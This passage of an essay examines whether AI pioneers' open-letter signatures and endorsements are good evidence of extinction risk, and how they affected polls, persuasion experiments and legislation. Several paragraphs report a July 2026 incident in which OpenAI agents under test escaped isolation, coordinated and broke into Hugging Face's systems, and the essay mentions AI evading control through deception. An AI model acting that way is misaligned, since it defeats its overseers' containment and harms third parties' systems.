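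Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

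They signed for the effects they hoped the letter would have. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would help companies justify being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators because he believed that they, not a thousand signatures, could make a difference. Others hoped to get the public's attention. When the students asked what worried them, the signatories mentioned misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. A few shared the fear of extinction raised in the letter. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind.

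The study has weaknesses. It was coursework without peer review, and about three quarters of the people the students approached did not contribute. Those with complicated reasons for signing may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. Neither online form asked about extinction, so the "large majority" is the students' reading of interviews and written comments. But the respondents approved how the paper represents them, and a handful of clear cases is enough to show that eminent experts may sign a letter whose central argument they reject.

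It is harder to sign the extinction statement because of only part of it. Vardi could sign the pause letter because of the parts about competition between companies, but the extinction statement is a single sentence about extinction. Hendrycks kept it short, which left so much out that each signature means less, but also made it clearer what the signatories had in common.

Barto signed both. In April 2023 he told Struckman and Kupiec about propaganda, unreliable chatbots and engineers who release products before testing them properly. He also described a problem closer to the extinction claim, that a system can optimise the objective its designers wrote down and produce a result they didn't want. A month later he signed the extinction statement. His signature doesn't show whether he had become more worried since April, or had always thought extinction possible but found other dangers more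 pressing.

### A signature as evidence

The first problem with treating a list of signatures as evidence is that the organisers choose whom to ask. The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of top researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter. An organiser who looks for worried scientists in a field of many thousands will find some, whether or not the worry is justified.

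The list of signatories would be easier to interpret if we knew how many people refused to sign. If the Center for AI Safety had approached 400 people and 350 had signed, the list would show near agreement among those it asked. If it had approached 5,000, the same list would show that most of them disagreed, were too busy, or don't sign public statements. Neither the list nor the press release gives the number. Organisers can also abandon a statement that attracts little support without the public ever hearing of it. Surveys have problems too, but the researchers at least report how many people they asked and how many declined.

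Signatures are also weaker evidence if signatories copy one another. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Hinton had a 60 percent chance of signing if AI is truly dangerous and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. His signature then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If Bengio has the same chances and decides independently, the two signatures together have a ratio of 3 × 3, or 9. If Bengio signs whatever Hinton signs, his signature adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 3. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to 350 names, so a long list may contain only a few independent judgements.

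Bengio was not copying Hinton, since he signed the pause letter before Hinton left Google and has explained his reasons at length. But the two are not fully independent, because both had read the same earlier arguments and watched chatbots improve. There is more reason to suspect copying further down the list. An employee who learns that Hinton and her own chief executive have signed has a reason to sign that has little to do with her own research. Baeza-Yates said the pause letter's main signatories mattered to him because their names might help it influence the public.

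A signature is good evidence that someone doesn't find a claim ridiculous and will say so in public, but weak evidence of how probable they think it is. This hardly matters for Hinton and Bengio, since anyone can read their reasons. But the signature is all readers have to go on for most of the others, and it is tempting to assume that they meant whatever Hinton and Bengio mean.

### The later statements

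In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement that does commit its signatories to a policy. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes the statement, which says the ban should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

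TechCentral.ie's *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025) counted more than 850 initial signatories, and the Future of Life Institute soon had almost 65,000. They were a very mixed group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also mentions Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The Institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Bengio and Hinton first.

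Prince Harry presumably knows no more than most people about whether a superintelligent machine would follow instructions. His signature still helps the campaign because one of its two conditions is public support, and he can attract some. The other condition is a broad scientific consensus. The text doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree, but it is hard to imagine anyone declaring such a consensus while Hinton and Bengio remained unconvinced. The call does not mention extinction, so someone could sign it solely because they fear mass unemployment or a threat to national security.

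"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them employees of companies building the most advanced models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later, including Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta staff also signed, although the company's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement.

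The employees wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone could sign the letter as a precaution without expecting a disaster.

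These signatories see new systems before the public does, so their worry deserves attention. They also earn their living from those systems, and some critics regard all such industry warnings as marketing. Signing was not obviously brave. Amodei signed on the first day, and a day after publication the blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee risked little by agreeing with her chief executive. The blogger was encouraged by the letter's impact and by the evidence that such a request could win so much support, but neither shows how dangerous the companies' products are.

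Interviews can reveal more than a list of names, because an interviewer can ask people what they expect, why, and what would change their minds. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI might soon take over AI research. That is a small number compared with 1,324.

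### A paper with reasons

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), which is much longer than the one-sentence 2023 statement. It revisits I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with new evidence. The co-authors include Barto, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

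They argue that AI systems are already taking over AI research, and that progress might speed up until years of advances take months or less. Whether this happens depends partly on a quantity they call r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research doubles. New ideas get harder to find, which pushes r down.

If AI systems did all the research, software that was twice as efficient would do research twice as fast. In that case, if r is 1.5, each doubling of the total research makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient (2 to the power 1.5), and the next doubling takes about 30 percent less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 40 percent longer than the last, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of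 AI research. At those values, and with no other obstacle, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

They then discuss the obstacles. The estimates of r rest on limited data and simplified models. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but if they do, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. They say they have no direct evidence on whether slow processes would hold progress back, though training a large model can take three months or more however clever the researchers are.

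This kind of argument is far more useful to an outsider than a signature. An economist can examine the estimate of r without relying on Hinton's reputation, and may be better qualified to do so than he is. A critic can accept that AI will speed up research but reject the claim that nothing will slow it down again. The paper also describes the data that would settle some of these questions, including how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated research. If the data contradicted the argument, readers would know which part had failed. The 2023 statement makes no prediction, so no such data could count against it.

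The paper gives much less support to the extinction claim. It presents extinction as the most extreme possible result of people losing control of AI. To illustrate how that loss of control might happen, it describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation during a test, communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is a worrying failure of containment, but it is far less serious than the death of everyone. To connect the two, the paper cites two earlier publications. Bengio is the first author of both and Hinton contributed to both, so the references lead back to the same two men.

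Hinton's and Bengio's names also shaped how people heard about the paper. The first author is Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, but Stan's headline begins with Hinton and Bengio, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, singles out Hinton's participation as noteworthy. Olson first writes that the authors say self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion. They had written "could", and he later reports that they think it far from certain. A co-author of a 22-author paper may not have checked every part of it, and readers who believe the estimate of r because Hinton's name is on the first page are treating the paper like another open letter.

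Much of the evidence that automation is advancing quickly comes from the companies themselves, so for now even a reader who checks every step of the argument has to take their word for some of the facts. Anthropic, for instance, reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form to officials and independent auditors.

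## Did the endorsements change what the public believed and whom it heard?

The organisers of the extinction statement hoped that well-known signatories would get people to take the danger seriously. A researcher could test this by showing several thousand people the same message about the risk of extinction, telling a random half that it came from Hinton and the rest that it came from an unknown programmer. If the first group ended up clearly more worried, Hinton's name would be the reason, since the groups would otherwise differ only by chance.

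No published experiment seems to have tested whether an endorsement from Hinton or Bengio changes what people believe about AI risk. Researchers have run similar experiments with less famous messengers, and pollsters have asked the public about extinction from AI many times since the two men spoke out.

### Experiments that varied the messenger

The closest experiment concerns AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy, and two read that it uses as much energy as whole countries do. In each pair, one group saw the text credited to a scientist and the other to a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that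 read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far the other groups' averages differed from that.

| Text | Credited to a scientist | Credited to a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The text had a large effect, and the messenger had almost none. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the study's many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be due to chance. The warnings also changed beliefs more than they changed opinions on policy. They raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by about 5 points, on a scale of the same length.

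This is some evidence that people respond more to what a message says than to who delivers it. But the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups had reason to think scientists stood behind the text. The scientist also wasn't famous. A Nobel laureate's endorsement might get people to listen to an argument that computers could kill everyone, even though few people need one to believe that computers use electricity.

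Studies on other subjects have similar results and limits. Brodeur and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which four messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. It made no difference which of them gave the advice, though the content did matter. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read arguments about various policies that were labelled as written by a human expert, labelled as written by an AI, or left unlabelled. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 points, and the AI label did not weaken them. However, the researchers had asked for every argument to cite expert sources and quote an expert by name, so readers who saw the AI label could still be persuaded by the expert quoted. The argument against geoengineering, for example, quoted the climate scientist Alan Robock.

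The messenger does matter when people have a reason to distrust it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used ChatGPT to challenge people's mistaken beliefs. When they first suggested that ChatGPT was biased against a person's party, its corrections had 28 percent less effect. Hinton has publicly denounced Donald Trump, so some Republicans may now discount his warnings about AI in the same way, although people of any party can fear extinction.

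### Polls after the warnings

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the extinction statement to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after its publication. It estimated that 59 percent of all American adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. The poll can't show that the statement changed anyone's mind, because there was no earlier poll on the same sentence.

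But Rethink Priorities had also asked in mid-April how much people worried about AI's negative effects on their daily lives, and repeated the question in June. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google, and he and Bengio signed the statement. The share of people who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24 percent. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50 percent would mean no change. The difference is small enough that worry may not have changed.

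So the warnings did not cause great alarm that spring, but they may still have had effects that this question would not measure. The question was about daily life, and a person can think that AI might one day cause extinction without worrying about it day to day. Many people also would not have heard of the statement, which was three days old.

Later pollsters used the same sentence. In July 2023 YouGov put it to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for regulation, and 70 percent agreed, according to the institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*. That October, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* covered nine countries for the British government. The consultancy Public First asked people in Britain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin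 and Soares 2026) reports much less agreement among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024.

| Source | Date | People asked | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% | 26% |
| AIPI | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% | Not given |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | October 2023 | 10,163 adults in nine countries | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) | 13% at most |
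| Public First | 2023 | UK public | 48% | 12% |
| Kestin and Soares | 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% | Not given |

The pollsters asked different populations and may have offered different answers, so the table doesn't establish a rise in the summer of 2023 followed by a fall. Fewer people agreed in Britain than in the United States, but fewer also disagreed, because more took neither side. The Harvard students were young, and Rethink Priorities had found the most disagreement among Americans aged 18 to 24.

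Agreement with the statement is also weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. In its June poll, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, but half of the population would say about 15 percent or less, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. In April, when it offered phrases instead of asking for a number, 66 percent chose "not at all likely". The two polls differed mainly in the form of the question, so the gap between their results does not show that the public became more worried in between.

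Some of those who disagreed with the statement may have rejected its comparison with nuclear war and pandemics but still supported action to reduce the risk from AI, as Rethink Priorities points out in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

More recent polls find broad support for strict rules. In autumn 2025 the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Two-thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, including 79 percent of those who knew the most about what AI can already do and 48 percent of those who knew the least. In June 2026, 65 percent of American voters preferred mandatory government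 review of the most capable models, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review, according to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

Both sponsors want more regulation, and the wording of the 2025 survey may have favored that position. Its questions about superhuman AI came after a statement that many AI researchers believe such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The answers therefore partly measure how people respond to an appeal to the authority of AI researchers. The direction of the result is still believable, because Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also found more concern about too little regulation than about too much, among experts as well as the public.

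Polls cannot show how much of this is due to Hinton and Bengio. Since 2023, people have used chatbots at work, seen their children use them for homework, and read about AI agents breaking into companies. They have had plenty of reasons to want rules, even if they had never heard of either scientist.

### Whom people trust on AI

Respondents to the 2025 survey also said whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities were the most trusted, and international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were also popular. One in five adults trusted nobody. The people who knew least about AI trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted professors.

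Most Americans are much more suspicious of the companies. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. TechSpot reports that CNBC later asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, and that at least 65 percent distrusted each one. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 percent.

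Hinton therefore probably gained credibility when he left Google, because he stopped being an industry insider and was still a professor. But a study in *PNAS Nexus*, which surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 about scientists in several fields, found that AI scientists scored lowest on almost every measure, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. People were particularly doubtful about how AI scientists deal with unintended consequences. This distrust may help a scientist who warns that his field has created something dangerous, because people who already suspect that AI scientists are careless may find the warning easy to believe.

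The public would be less worried about AI if it simply followed experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do or bring about. The experts expected lower risks and greater benefits. A few famous scientists who warn of disaster could still influence the public more than a hundred calmer colleagues, because most people never hear from those colleagues. The paper cites Neri and Cozman (2019), who argue that experts' public statements amplify fears of existential risk in particular, because those fears have rested more on what experts say than on actual incidents.

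### Audiences that heard the arguments

Bengio and LeCun publicly debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" on 22 June 2023 (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio supported it alongside Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it. Munk Debates reported that only 3 percent had changed their opinions by the end, which would make the final vote about 64 to 36. The blog Global Nerdy reported a 4 percent change. LeCun and Mitchell won because the winner is the side that gains votes, though a clear majority still supported the resolution.

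A shift this small suggests that people who have already formed a view don't abandon it because a Turing Award winner tells them to. Two winners argued opposite sides, so the audience couldn't easily defer to both. The shift doesn't prove that LeCun had the better arguments, or that he persuaded people more than Mitchell did. It could also be the difference between larger groups who switched in opposite directions.

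An event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

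About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

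Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 7 raised theirs and 1 lowered theirs. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them, but 2 people are too few to draw conclusions about experts in general.

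The study measured how an argument affected people who were already interested in the subject. They chose to attend a talk about human extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Everyone heard the same speaker, and no comparison group heard a different talk, so nobody can separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of his manner or of Harvard's name on the invitation. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to, and the results were written up by Kestin, the moderator, and Soares, the speaker. Even so, the event is evidence that a speaker without a Turing Award or a Nobel Prize can change newcomers' minds.

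The general public seems harder to move with talk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of AI warnings on 1,063 people. Extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), both sides responded well to a story that began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many people such a story would persuade. But campaigners in 2026 could point to something that had happened, whereas in 2023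 they had relied much more on the word of people like Hinton.

### The Matthew effect

Even if the pioneers changed few minds, they may have changed whose warnings people heard. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, colleagues tend to credit the famous one. This makes the famous scientist more famous, which brings even more credit for the next paper. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have will be given more.

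Merton thought the effect was unfair to individuals but could be useful to science. Researchers can't read everything, so a well-known name on a good idea helps them notice it. But a well-known name can also help a bad idea spread, and a good idea from an unknown scientist may go unnoticed until someone famous repeats it.

The extinction claim fits this pattern quite well. Many people probably first encountered Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about power-seeking in an interview with Hinton. He admits he came late to the subject, but people who read only the headline won't learn who made the argument before him.

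People can lose credit for an idea and still gain a larger audience for it. Most academics once avoided the subject of AI risk, but in 2026 Harvard's Division of Science helped host a talk by Soares. Hinton and Bengio may have made that easier, but so did ChatGPT, which gave the public a reason to care what AI might become. The two influences came at almost the same time, so we can't tell from one invitation which mattered more.

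### Gebru, Whittaker and the earlier warnings

Other critics of AI had less reason to welcome the attention Hinton received. Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when the company forced her out after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell the following year. When Hinton resigned in 2023 and newspapers around the world reported his warning, many people in technology pointed out that Gebru and Mitchell had spoken up while they still had jobs to lose, according to the Daily Dot.

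Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, described Hinton's interviews to Fast Company as an "autumn-years redemption tour." She was disappointed that he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell, who took real risks much earlier in their careers. Hinton didn't respond to the magazine. He told CNN that month that Gebru and Mitchell's concerns were rather different from his, and less existentially serious than the risk of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

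Hinton is right that the concerns were different. The Daily Dot quotes a user who thought he was raising "the very same" concerns as Gebru, but her paper warned about problems such as bias in the models, while he most feared a loss of human control. So the public did not disbelieve a warning from her and then believe the same warning from him. His reply doesn't answer Whittaker, though. She had asked why he did not stand by colleagues who were punished for criticising their employer, and he could have done that without thinking their subject was the most important one. His comparison also leaves out probability. Extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring program, but people were already losing jobs because of biased programs, while extinction might never happen.

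People did listen to Gebru. Within two weeks of her departure, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition protesting it. In May 2023 Fortune (2023) included her among the many people calling for urgent regulation. But in 2020 much of the attention went to Google's treatment of her and what it showed about corporate influence and the lack of diversity in technology, which left less for the paper's contents.

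Hinton's prestige very probably explains part of the difference. Prejudice may explain some of it too, as Gebru was one of very few Black women in Google's research division. But his warning was more dramatic than hers, and by 2023 millions of people had tried a chatbot, which almost nobody had done when she was forced out. To isolate the effect of the speaker, someone would have to run the experiment from the start of this section with the same message, attributed to Gebru for some participants and to Hinton for others.

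Her supporters complain more broadly that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harm that AI is already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes both sides of this dispute. Critics say that the extinction claim distracts regulators, academics and funders, and that it suits companies to have people discuss a hypothetical future instead of their current products. People who worry about extinction dispute that they have taken resources from anyone. The paper also points out that the two groups support many of the same policies, so a law that one group wins may help the other.

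Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. One worry about AI even seems to encourage others. In the environmental experiment, people who read that AI uses a lot of energy also became gloomier about its effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points on the 200-point scale.

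That answers the complaint as far as it concerns public opinion. But the critics were at least as worried about regulators and funders, who have to choose between problems because time spent on one leaves less for the others. Survey participants can fear both extinction and biased software without having to make that choice.

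## Did governments act on the endorsements?

Within six months of the extinction statement, Britain had held the first global summit on AI safety and the American president had ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. The timing alone doesn't show that Hinton and Bengio were responsible. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT the previous winter, and the heads of AI companies were meeting the same officials. A minister quoting the scientists, or changing a plan after hearing them, is better evidence. Even a quotation can mislead, because politicians like to cite eminent people to support decisions they have already made.

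### Britain and the Bletchley summit

A week after the pause letter came out in March 2023, British ministers published a plan that emphasised innovation and proposed no new AI law. On 24 April, a week before Hinton's resignation became news, they promised £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Hassabis, Altman and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May. The official statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed, so Sunak had already heard about the danger from the heads of the AI companies when the extinction statement appeared six days later.

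Sunak still responded quickly to the statement, saying that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed a risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and that the government was looking at it "very carefully". A week later he announced the summit. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the whole sentence, attributing it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, said some experts thought it would never happen, and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

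The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They listed keeping AI under control among their concerns but did not mention extinction. They promised to cooperate on research and to meet again. Sunak's government passed no law on advanced AI before it lost office in July 2024.

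Sunak's speech is a very clear case of an official citing the scientists, and it shows that he drew words and a justification from the statement. He might have acted without it, since the taskforce already existed, the executives already had his attention, and a summit suited a government that wanted an international role after Brexit. The endorsements probably mattered most in turning his attention to the largest future dangers, when a summit on AI might otherwise have concentrated on jobs or misinformation.

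### The international report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

Sunak had compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Bengio leads a team of researchers who read the literature and write the chapters, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The team describes the evidence but does not recommend policies. Over 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate members of a panel that comments on drafts. Other academics, companies and campaign groups also comment, and the writers then decide what to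 change. The IPCC gives governments more power, because they must approve its summaries line by line.

When Bengio tells an interviewer that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, listeners have only his word for it. In the report, he and his colleagues have to cite studies and answer reviewers who disagree with them. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks fears of superintelligence are overblown. A civil servant can cite the report without first deciding whether to trust Bengio, because much of its authority now comes from a process that other people can inspect.

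The report's conclusions are also much more cautious than Bengio's own. It gives no probability of extinction. The 2025 edition records that some experts consider a loss of control in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest chance of happening but deserves attention because it would be so severe. According to the 2026 edition, current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own, and experts still disagree about how likely it is. Reporting this disagreement is more honest than giving a number, but it also makes it easy for ministers to do nothing.

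Britain chose Bengio to chair the report after he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and a sceptic in the same post might have given less space to loss of control. The report is more reliable than Bengio's opinion alone, but it isn't independent of that opinion.

The International AI Safety Report is also slow. The first edition covered evidence up to early December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model that were strong enough for Bengio to add a separate note. His team later published shorter updates between editions. The 2026 edition's description of what current systems could do was written before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States, one of the two countries that matter most to the report's subject, stopped backing it with that edition.

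### The Senate in 2023

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. All three had signed the extinction statement. Bengio told the senators that he and Hinton now expected human-level AI much sooner than they once had.

He then named four things that determine how much harm an AI system could do: who has access to it, whether its goals match people's intentions, how intelligent it is, and how much it can act on the world. A government can try to limit the harm through each of these, for example by restricting access to the most capable models or keeping a system off the internet. He also asked for much more safety research.

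About six weeks later the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed that companies should need a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. The proposal fits Bengio's testimony well, but the senators may have taken the idea from Altman, who had recommended a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May, ten weeks before Bengio appeared. Congress never passed the proposal.

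Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from executives, academics and campaigners. Bengio and Ng both attended the one on 6 December 2023, which covered "doomsday scenarios". Ng worried that regulators might stifle innovation in the name of safety, so a senator inclined to defer to a famous scientist would still have had to choose between him and Bengio. When Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024, their most specific request was for $32 billion a year of public spending on AI research outside defence. They left most questions about binding rules to other committees.

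President Joe Biden had acted sooner, with an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. The order defined the models of concern by three dangers, one of which was that a system might evade human control through deception. A mild form of the extinction claim had therefore entered American policy. But Biden's officials had spent months negotiating with the companies, which had agreed to voluntary safety commitments in July. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

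### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing a strict law. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. The final bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

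Both sides recruited famous scientists. Hinton and Bengio, with Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation. Hinton called its approach very sensible. LeCun and Ng opposed it, mainly because they thought it would punish people for building a general technology that others might misuse. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li also opposed it, in an article for Fortune. She had built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest that AlexNet won. Li supported some AI regulation but feared this bill would discourage companies from sharing their models with universities and small firms.

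Their interests also differed. LeCun worked for Meta, which would have had to comply with the bill, Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies, and Li had recently founded an AI company. Of the two supporters, Hinton had left Google and Bengio was a professor, which makes them somewhat more credible on whether companies could bear the cost. But none of the five was an expert on liability law or on how start-ups respond to it.

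The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model for something risky, so it would apply strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

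Newsom's reasons for the veto concerned the design of the law, where scientific expertise helps least. He did not say that Hinton and Bengio were wrong about the danger. His reasons also differed somewhat from those of opponents such as Ng and Li, who would have objected even more to a bill that also covered small models. Other pressures may explain the veto better than his letter does. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors had lobbied against the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who cited Li's opposition in her own statement.

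On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other academics would help the state work out better rules. Their group's June 2025 report recommended more openness from companies, protection for whistleblowers, and outside checks. In September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require outside audits.

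The contest suggests that endorsements from famous scientists partly cancel out. Legislators could quote a founder of the field whichever way they voted, so they were free to decide on other grounds. Li's endorsement may have been the most useful of the five, because she offered the governor a way to reject the bill while still taking AI seriously.

### After Hinton's Nobel Prize

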